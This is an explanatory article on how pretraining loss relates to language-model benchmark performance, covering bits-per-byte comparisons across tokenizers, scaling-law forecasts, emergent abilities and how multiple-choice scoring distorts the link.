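# Pretraining loss and downstream capability: how stable is the relationship?

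## What is pretraining loss, and what links it to capability?

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Developers track it during and after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and they often treat it as a stand-in for what the model can do. Users, however, want working code or correct answers and care little about how well the model predicts the next word of a web page. Whether models with the same loss have the same capability is an empirical question.

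How closely capability follows loss matters to anyone who forecasts or regulates AI by its inputs, because a developer can count the arithmetic operations used in training (the training compute) and measure the loss before anyone has tested the finished system. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a metric to inform safety standards shared between developers. Such a standard limits capability only to the extent that capability follows loss.

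### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different developers use different tokenizers. During pretraining, the model goes through its training text and, at each position, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining produces a base model.

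A model could do well on its training text by memorising it. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the predictions there. For a held-out text of N tokens, the pretraining loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. It is measured in nats. Before averaging, a token contributes 0 nats if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 nats at probability 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01, so a confident mistake raises the loss much more than a hesitant one.

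Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token and the model gives probabilities of 0.05 to "really", 0.4 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate", the negative natural logs of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30 nats. The loss is their mean, 2.07. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.9, which means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about eight equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

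A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model useful: instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores highly. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets the model apply it.

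Pretraining loss reflects only the first of these stages. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on RL at all. Measuring the same loss again on the finished product would not help much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that a fine-tuned model predicts responses to queries and no longer models arbitrary text. A loss figure published under a product's name is therefore normally the base model's loss.

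### Why lower loss means better compression

Any model that assigns probabilities to the next token can also compress text, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The ideal code for a token of probability p is −log₂ p bits long, which is the token's contribution to the loss, converted to bits. In the chocolate example, the three probabilities multiply to 0.002, so the three words take about 9 bits to encode, compared with 176 bits as plain text, including spaces. A receiver who runs the same model can reproduce the probabilities and recover the words exactly.

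A method called arithmetic coding encodes the whole message to within a bit or two of the ideal length, so lowering the loss on a text shortens its encoding by the same proportion. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) therefore concludes that the standard training objective is already a maximum-compression objective.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, used Qwen3 models to compress English news articles from 2026, published after the models' release. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte. The compression program gzip reduced this to 3.03, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 0.80, and the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.60. These figures exclude the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Greene estimated that, with the weights included, even the smallest model would beat zstd, a stronger conventional compressor, only on data sets of about 2.9 gigabytes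 or more. Excluding the weights hardly matters for judging a predictor, but it means that "better compression" here refers only to the encoded text.

### Comparing models that use different tokenizers

The loss defined above is an average per token, which causes trouble as soon as two models cut text differently. Say that model A has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and that its average token covers 4.0 bytes of text. Model B has a loss of 0.70 nats, but its tokens cover only 3.2 bytes. B looks better. It also has to make 1,250 predictions to get through text that A covers in 1,000. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) turns nats into bits, and dividing again by the bytes per token gives a common unit, bits per byte:

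- Model A: 0.80 / 0.693 / 4.0 = 0.289 bits per byte
- Model B: 0.70 / 0.693 / 3.2 = 0.316 bits per byte

So the model with the lower per-token loss is the worse predictor, and it would need about 9% more bits to encode the same file. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, observes that per-token perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. The bias arises because each of their tokens has to account for more text. The token lengths in the example are realistic, since *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives about 4.73 bytes per token for its Llama 3.2 baseline on English web text. The same problem can affect comparisons between one developer's own models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's published loss series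 may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that it is the product of tokens per byte and the model's bits per token, both of which depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte still compares two complete predictors fairly, each with its tokenizer included, and misleads only someone who attributes the whole difference to the neural network. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) regard division by bytes as a partial remedy and prefer to give all models the same vocabulary, which is practical in an experiment but impossible for models that are already trained.

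Loss per byte is harder to compare between languages. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, according to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), so the same content can have a lower loss per byte in Khmer merely because it takes up more bytes.

### The choice of held-out text

A model has no single "true" loss, so a loss figure means little, even in bits per byte, unless we know which text it was measured on. Greene's largest model had a loss of 0.60 bits per byte on the news articles and 1.87 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*.

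Paloma is a benchmark built around this problem. Magnusson and colleagues assembled 16 sources of English text and code and divided them into 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, programming languages and academic fields. In their most extreme case, a model had a perplexity of 391,171 (12.9 nats) on one collection of arXiv papers and 14 (2.6 nats) on an overlapping collection of academic papers. They warn that such gaps can come from how collectors processed the files rather than how well a model has learned the subject, and that a model that fits a domain better does not necessarily perform better at the tasks people in that domain do.

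They also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the loss. This makes it harder to infer capability from the average loss, because the few tokens that determine whether a mathematical answer is correct may barely affect it.

In practice the choice of text varies. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a public set of 18,523 documents from books, web pages, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its published series on text from its own codebase. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do better on such a test, whatever its abilities elsewhere. Because of this problem, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmark scores instead of loss to compare models trained on different data sets, even though the scores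 are noisier.

### Four links from compute to a finished system

Four relationships connect the compute a developer uses to the system a customer uses, and each can fail on its own.

The link between compute and loss is the best known. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) summarises the finding that loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase, following a power law. In its simplest form this is L ≈ A · C^(−α), where L is loss, C is compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by 11%. However, a change in data, architecture or optimisation settings can alter the constants.

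Next comes the loss-to-task link, from loss on general text to loss on a test. Task loss is the loss on the correct answer of a benchmark question, with the question as context. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, describe the relationship with a shifted power law that they take from earlier work:

L_task ≈ K · (L − E)^κ + E_task

Here E and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach on general text and on the task, while K and κ set the shape of the curve relating the two losses. Compute does not appear in the equation because both sides are losses of the same model. Two models could reach the same L with very different amounts of compute and still fall on the same curve.

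The scoring link turns task loss into a reported score, such as accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.20 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.30. The model gets no credit. If more training raises the right answer to 0.29 while the wrong answer stays at 0.30, the task loss falls from 1.61 to 1.24 nats, but the score is still zero. A further rise to 0.31 lowers the task loss only slightly, to 1.17, but gives the model full credit. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe direct predictions of accuracy from compute as usually noisy, so they track task loss.

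The last link, post-training, connects a base model's performance to that of the system built from it. Pretraining loss does not reflect how much RL a developer adds or how good the harness is, so two companies could start from identical base models and sell products of quite different ability.

A forecast that starts from compute depends on all four links holding. Starting from a measured loss instead removes the dependence on the compute-to-loss link, which is an advantage when training methods are improving quickly, but the forecast still depends just as much on the other three.

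### What "stable" means

People who say that capability is a stable function of loss can mean any of four things, which the table illustrates with two invented model families. A family here means models of different sizes that one developer trained with broadly the same data and recipe. Let x be the input to a link (such as compute or loss), y the output, and g a curve fitted to existing models.

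| Pattern | Form | Family A's score as loss falls from 0.60 to 0.55 bits per byte | Family B's score over the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve for all models | y = g(x) | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 |
| Parallel curves with constant offsets | y = g(x) + a, with a different a for each family | 50 to 60 | 55 to 65 |
| Curves with different slopes | y = a + b · g(x), with a different a and b for each family | 50 to 60 | 50 to 70 |
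| No usable curve | no g predicts y well enough | 50 to 60 | anywhere from 40 to 75 at either loss |

If all model families follow one curve, a loss figure from an unfamiliar developer is enough to predict the score. When families differ by a constant offset, someone must also test one model from that developer to work out the offset, which is 5 points in the example. When the slopes differ, one test is not enough, because the gap between families changes with loss. If the lines in the table continue back to a loss of 0.65, family B would score 30 there and family A 40, so B is behind among weak models but ahead among strong ones.

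Whether a fitted curve is usable depends on its purpose. A fit that is off by four points can separate a weak model from a strong one but is useless for ranking two models of similar ability. The choice of metric also matters. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so two curves that run parallel in task loss must converge in accuracy as they approach that limit.

All four patterns describe models that developers have built so far, under the incentives they had. A curve might not hold under a cap on compute or loss, because developers would change their methods in response. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

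Huang and colleagues found some support for a single curve. They measured how well 31 public base models from many organisations compressed recent web text, code and mathematics papers, in bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte. In each of the three areas, the correlation with average scores on 12 benchmarks was about −0.94 or −0.95, and a straight line missed the average scores by only two to four percentage points. That is a strong result for models with such different origins. But an error of that size could mask offsets of two or three points between model families, and the main comparison leaves out post-training and models too weak to score reliably. The models also differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and size all at once, so the fit can't be used to tell which of these would shift the curve. To find out, researchers have to hold the recipe fixed and change one thing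 at a time.

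## Within one training recipe, does loss predict task performance?

Pretraining loss does not necessarily track test scores, because it is averaged over documents and few of them look like exam questions. Two models could have the same loss even if one is better at predicting cooking pages and the other is better at predicting algebra.

When models share their training text, tokenizer and architecture, and differ only in size and length of training, those with the same loss get similar scores on most tests.

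### Models of different sizes at the same loss

An early demonstration, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), used OPT, a set of open models that Meta trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. It examined checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, for six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. A small model late in training can have the same perplexity as a large one early in training, so checkpoints make it possible to compare sizes at equal loss. The paper tested the models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection, with two solved examples before each question.

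The average accuracy curves of the six model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity on held-out text, but separated when plotted against compute. With equal compute, the smaller models (except the very smallest) did better than the larger ones, because a larger model processes less text with the same compute. With equal numbers of training tokens, the larger models did better. Loss was therefore a better measure of a model's progress than its size, its compute or the amount of text it had processed.

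The same study suggests a reason. Xia and colleagues tracked predictions of individual tokens during training and found that models of different sizes made similar predictions at similar perplexity. Tokens that had stopped improving in a small model, mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, had stopped improving in larger ones too. They conclude that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order. If all models do follow the same order, average loss is enough to show how far along it a model is.

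The overlap had exceptions. Models of different sizes behaved differently, even at equal perplexity, on text that Xia and colleagues generated by amplifying the preferences of the 125-million-parameter model over those of the 30-billion-parameter one. Their downstream results cover only multiple-choice questions and are mostly averaged over tasks, which could hide disagreements on single tasks.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with one tokenizer and one architecture. The three longest runs trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Twelve tests covered factual questions, common sense, reading, pronoun resolution, exams and arithmetic word problems in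 both languages. On eight of the 12, the correlation between score and loss was between −0.96 and −0.99, and the plotted points didn't separate by model size.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run differ from finished models because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with a complete schedule, at sizes from 300 million to 6 billion parameters and on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These finished models also fell largely on common curves. Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters, fell on curves of their own, except for the first tenth of the largest model's training. Du and colleagues could not place the two families on a shared curve because the losses came from different text and different tokenizers.

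The other four tests were two sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and a set of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K, in both languages. On these tests, all three long runs stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then improved. The correlations were weaker, between −0.83 and −0.90, as one would expect when scores are flat over much of the loss range.

This led Du and colleagues to revise a well-known definition. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the revised version, models with higher loss lack the ability and models with lower loss have it. The two are connected. With a fixed number of training tokens, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β, where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely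 large model. A loss threshold L* then corresponds to a size threshold:

N* = N₀ · (L* − L∞)^(−1/β)

Suppose L* is 2.2, β is 0.34 and L∞ is 2.0. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.9 and the other constants stay the same, the model size at which the ability appears falls by about 70%. The size threshold therefore changes with the amount of training text, even though the loss threshold is fixed.

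A threshold in loss, though, makes forecasting nearly as hard as a threshold in model size does. A curve fitted to models with losses between 2.3 and 3.0 nats would be flat at 25% on MMLU and would not predict the rise at lower losses. Xia and colleagues also found a group of tasks that improved sharply once perplexity fell below 8, or 2.1 nats. The similarity between the two thresholds means little because the studies used different text and tokenizers. The studies disagree about how abrupt such rises are, which depends partly on how tasks are scored.

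### Predicting loss first and error second

These comparisons need the loss of a model that already exists. To forecast the performance of a model that has not been trained, a developer first predicts its loss from the planned compute and then converts that loss into an error rate. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested this procedure in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on three public web collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) with the same tokenizer and fitted separate curves for each collection.

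Their first curve covers the compute-to-loss link:

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^α + b·M^(−α)) · C^(−α)

C is training compute, M is the number of training tokens per parameter, E is the lowest achievable loss, and a, b and α are fitted constants. M matters because developers often train a small model on far more text than would minimise loss for the training compute, since a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. In this equation, such over-training raises the loss at a given compute but does not change the exponent α.

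The second curve converts loss into the share of questions that a model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that a very bad model would approach, and k and γ determine how quickly error falls as loss decreases. Because perplexity is exp(L), the reduction in error below ε is a power law in perplexity.

With the invented values ε = 0.8, k = 2 and γ = 0.6, a loss of 3.0 nats gives exp(−1.8) = 0.165 and an error rate of 0.8 − 2 × 0.165, or 46.9%. At 2.5 nats, exp(−1.5) is 0.223 and the error rate is 35.4%. Reducing the loss by half a nat in this range therefore lowers the error rate by about 11.5 percentage points. The formula describes only a limited range. With these constants, it gives a negative error rate at losses below about 1.53 nats, unless the floor E is higher than that and the loss cannot fall so far.

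A mistake in the predicted loss changes the predicted error rate in proportion to the slope of the second curve, kγ·exp(−γL). At 2.5 nats the slope is 0.27, so a mistake of 0.01 nats changes the predicted error rate by 0.27 percentage points. If a developer predicts a loss of 2.50 and the finished model's loss is 0.7% higher, at 2.5175, its error rate will be 35.8% instead of 35.4%, a difference few people would notice. The curve gets steeper as models improve. At 2.0 nats the slope is 0.36, so the same absolute mistake in the loss changes the predicted error rate by a third more.

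Gadre and colleagues fitted a curve to five small training runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together. The prediction was off by 0.7%, as was their prediction for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens.

For the second curve, they added a sixth run, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the average error over 17 tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which needed about 20 times the compute of the six runs, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value with RedPajama as training text, 0.14% with C4 and 2.9% with RefinedWeb. For the heavily over-trained RedPajama model, it was off by 3.6%. The two smallest misses look partly lucky compared with the others, but if the true error rate is 50%, even a 3.6% miss is less than two percentage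 points.

The accuracy depended heavily on that sixth run. Without it, the prediction error for the RedPajama model grew from 0.05% to 10.6%. In the invented example, an error of that size at 2.5 nats would be 3.8 percentage points, and the loss prediction would have to be off by eight times 0.7% to cause the same error. Developers can predict loss from very small models, but they need considerably larger ones to learn how loss relates to task performance.

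Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 tasks because models of about 150 million parameters already did clearly better than chance on them, which excludes tests like MMLU. Averaging across the tasks also helped, since single tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text.

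The first curve also describes only well-tuned models. Before the main experiment, Gadre and colleagues trained 435 small models to find good settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this search matters, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 settings of the training procedure per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 settings the law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict larger models. A developer who skips the search may wrongly conclude that compute does not predict loss, because poor tuning can hide the relationship.

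### Forecasts of large models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The team first related training compute to task loss, using only small runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP on the planned data mix. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy. The forecast slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy, even though that model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the first step.

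That is a long way to extrapolate. But the paper shows the result for only one benchmark, and near the top of an S-shaped curve even a sizeable error in task loss hardly changes the accuracy. The recipe was not entirely fixed either. Meta added its older Llama 2 models for the second step, presumably because the small runs covered only the lower part of the curve. Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer, so the forecast depended on task loss mapping to accuracy in much the same way in both model families.

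*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a routine procedure using a "ladder" of small models. Together, these models use about 1% of the compute planned for the target model, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The developer fits task loss as a function of model size and number of training tokens, and then accuracy as a function of task loss. Treating size and tokens as separate variables lets the fit cover models that don't have the best balance between the two, which Llama 3's first step could not do because it used total compute.

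Llama 3 and the ladders use task loss as the intermediate step in predicting benchmark scores, while Gadre and colleagues use loss on general text. Task loss is more closely related to the score, but the developer must fit a new curve for every benchmark. Because forecasts based on task loss don't use loss on general text, their success gives only indirect support to a safety standard based on pretraining loss. The results of Xia, Du, Gadre and their colleagues bear directly on such a standard.

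Some researchers predict accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that in controlled settings accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute. This is compatible with using loss as the predictor. If the recipe and the number of tokens per parameter are fixed, compute determines loss, so either can serve as the input. When the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, as it did among the OPT checkpoints, compute no longer determines where a model falls on the curve, but loss still does.

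Every forecast based on general loss assumes that one average captures everything relevant about a model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) disputes this assumption and argues that the usual fixed S-shaped curve from loss to score is too rigid. It instead uses a neural network that takes in the probabilities of individual validation tokens and the model's past scores. The objection is strong for single tasks, where predictions from average loss can be badly wrong even when the recipe is fixed. It matters less for averages over many tasks, which Gadre and colleagues predicted to within a few percent using three constants.

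### Tests with repeated and paraphrased text

Changing only a model's size and the length of its training is a fairly weak test of whether loss predicts task performance. Recent work has tried harder tests because developers' compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. Developers can respond by training on the same documents many times or by having another model rewrite them. Both change how much a unit of compute lowers the loss, and they might also change how well a model with a given loss performs on tasks.

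Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best way to train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They tried repeated passes, much stronger weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), averaging the outputs of several models, and distillation, in which a new model learns partly from text generated by an existing one. They chose among these by validation loss alone and ran benchmarks only at the end. Lower loss was associated with lower average error on three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, and the best group of averaged models beat the best model without the stronger weight decay by more than 9%.

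This is good evidence because the benchmarks were held back, so nobody could have tuned the recipes to them. It also shows that the curve holds across changes in training method as well as size. But the models were weak, with losses above 3 nats, and the three tests were easy and chosen to suit them.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) ran a much larger comparison, using over 250,000 GPU-hours. Their models ranged from 14 million to 600 million parameters but shared one architecture, and all the training text came from one corpus, Dolma-3. Some models trained on each document once and others up to 64 times. A third group trained on the original documents plus up to 16 paraphrases of each, written by a small language model in styles such as questions, FAQs and tables.

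To predict the loss of such models, Qin and colleagues converted each repeated or paraphrased token into a fraction of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of extra ones, and r is D′/D. η is the average value of an extra token as a fraction of a fresh one's, between 0 and 1. The formula η·r = R·(1 − e^(−r/R)) fit the results well. However long training continues, the extra tokens are never worth more than R times the original text. For example, if a developer has 1 billion tokens, R is 5, and the model goes through the text five times, then r is 4 and the 4 billion repeated tokens are worth about 2.75 billion fresh ones. R was smaller for larger models and for larger amounts of text per parameter.

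Once fresh text runs out, the same amount of compute therefore no longer reduces loss by the same amount. Predictions of loss also became less accurate. When Qin and colleagues fitted the equation to their two smallest sizes and predicted the rest, the predictions were typically off by about 8%. At 2.5 nats in the invented example above, an error of that size would shift the predicted error rate by 5 percentage points, even if the second curve were perfect.

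Qin and colleagues found the same relationship between validation loss and task performance for every model size and both ways of stretching the data. They plotted two measures against validation loss in bits per byte. The first was the loss on correct answers for tests too hard for such small models to pass, including GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. The second was mean accuracy on five easier tests. For each measure, all the models fell on a single curve, and the same held for each task separately. They call validation loss "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that once it is known, the details of training give no further information about capability.

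Training on text rewritten as questions and answers could easily have made a model better at answering questions than its loss implied, but it did not. Still, these models all fall within one training recipe, since every paraphrase came from a document in Dolma-3, which also supplied the validation text. Lourie and colleagues call the general pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence", with the condition that the pretraining data stay fixed.

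In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on text from a single web corpus and varied the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates. Results on eight benchmarks were noisier than the loss, but where they formed a smooth curve, the best batch size was the one that minimised loss. Min also found one case in which loss and accuracy disagreed.

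The exception was DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately for a while, here 32 steps, before a central procedure combines their updates. After 5,722 steps, the DiLoCo model had a higher loss than an ordinary run (3.128 nats against 3.091) but answered more HellaSwag questions correctly (45.8% against 40.7%). The ordinary run was still slightly ahead on task loss for the same questions, at 0.898 bits per byte to 0.903, so in this comparison the disagreement arose in the scoring link, between task loss and accuracy. The scoring link cannot fully explain DiLoCo's results, because at 3,815 steps DiLoCo was ahead on task loss too, despite a pretraining loss 0.011 nats higher than the best ordinary run's. Min considers the method promising but the evidence inconclusive.

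The gaps in loss here are tiny. Even between two ordinary runs of 5,722 steps with different batch sizes, the run whose loss was 0.03 nats higher scored 2.5 percentage points higher on HellaSwag. On the invented curve, a loss 0.03 nats higher at this level corresponds to a score about 0.6 points lower. Models this close in loss can easily rank in the opposite order on a single benchmark, even when they share a training corpus and an architecture.

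## Why do some benchmarks not follow the loss?

When a benchmark score does not follow the loss, the model's ability may have changed in a way that the average loss doesn't reflect, or it may have changed smoothly and the scoring rule turned that change into a jump, a plateau or noise. A developer can fix the second problem by replacing the scoring rule, but this won't make an abrupt change in ability easier to forecast.

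### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the relationship weakens on multiple-choice tests. They scored five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks, question by question. On such tests the model usually writes nothing. The testing software reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and calculates the score in four steps:

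1. It records the log-probability of the right answer. With the sign reversed, this is the task loss on that question.
2. It exponentiates this to get a probability, which is often small because the model could have continued the text in countless other ways.
3. It divides that probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. It awards 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average over all questions.

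Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each step's result for each question tracked training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, the science test in Meta's Llama 3 forecast, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step left rank correlations unchanged, because exponentiation preserves order. After the third step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

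Most of the damage therefore begins when the wrong options enter the calculation. An invented question with four options shows why:

| Model | Probability of right answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Task loss (nats) | Right answer's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.015, 0.010, 0.005 | 3.91 | 40% | 1 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.025, 0.003, 0.002 | 3.91 | 40% | 0 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.004, 0.003, 0.003 | 4.61 | 50% | 1 |

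Models A and B have the same task loss and the same share, but B gets no credit because it put most of its remaining probability on one wrong answer. Model C has a higher task loss than B but answers correctly. Real answers also differ in length, and comparing their raw probabilities would put long ones at a disadvantage. A common method, described in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), therefore adjusts each option's probability for its length.

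Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these differences don't average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so there is no reason to expect the shifts to cancel. They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options both tend to rise with compute, presumably because better models learn what kind of phrase could answer the question. But at any given probability for the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

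This is a strong explanation for why single questions are hard to predict. Forecasts of a whole benchmark can still be good within one recipe, as the Llama 3 result shows, if the probabilities of the wrong options also change in a regular way. A new recipe could change those probabilities differently, and task loss would not measure the difference.

### Jumps created by the scoring rule

Scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, considered tasks in which every token of an answer must be right. If a model gives each correct token probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an n-token answer right with probability

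accuracy ≈ pⁿ = exp(−nL)

where L is the loss per token of the answer. For a five-token answer, this gives:

| Loss per token (nats) | Probability of each correct token | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.51 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.22 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount from each row to the next, while the share of fully correct answers rises by 5 percentage points at first and by 26 at the end. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden. With ten-token answers and p = 0.5, a model gets about one question in 1,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

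The paper tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is only suggestive, since both rules are very common.

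In a more direct test with Google's LaMDA models, jumps in multiple-choice scores disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). A lower Brier score is better.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a measured ability can appear all at once when an underlying score rises smoothly with scale s, as z = a·log s + b, but the benchmark gives credit only when z exceeds a threshold. An average can also hide progress if a model gets worse at easy questions while improving on hard ones.

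A jump in exact-match accuracy can reflect a real gain in usefulness even when a smoother score improves gradually, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. The smoother score is valuable mainly as an early warning, since it improves while accuracy is still near zero.

A smooth score can still be hard to predict. In the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, the Brier score tracked compute on individual questions no better than the right answer's share did, because both depend on the wrong options. In the example above, models A and B have the same task loss but Brier scores of 0.50 and 0.62.

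### Jumps that remain under smooth scores

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval, two of the exam benchmarks on which they had found a loss threshold. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they caution that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance. A model that chooses one of four options at random with complete confidence has an expected Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option a probability of 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is no better at picking the right answer.

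Another explanation for the jumps is that chance decides whether a training run acquires some abilities (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*). Each run has a random seed, a number that determines things like the initial weights. Scaling studies usually include only one model per size, so they can't show how much the seed matters.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of models in the successful cluster grew gradually with model size.

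Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed ones 5%, and doubling a model's size raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. The average score over many runs rises from 27.5% to 50%, but a researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump from 5% to 80%, or no change at all. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they used a smooth score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule alone had not produced the clusters.

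They also tested this on language models. Training many large models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored at roughly chance level or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but not in the pretraining loss, whose distribution across seeds had a single smooth peak.

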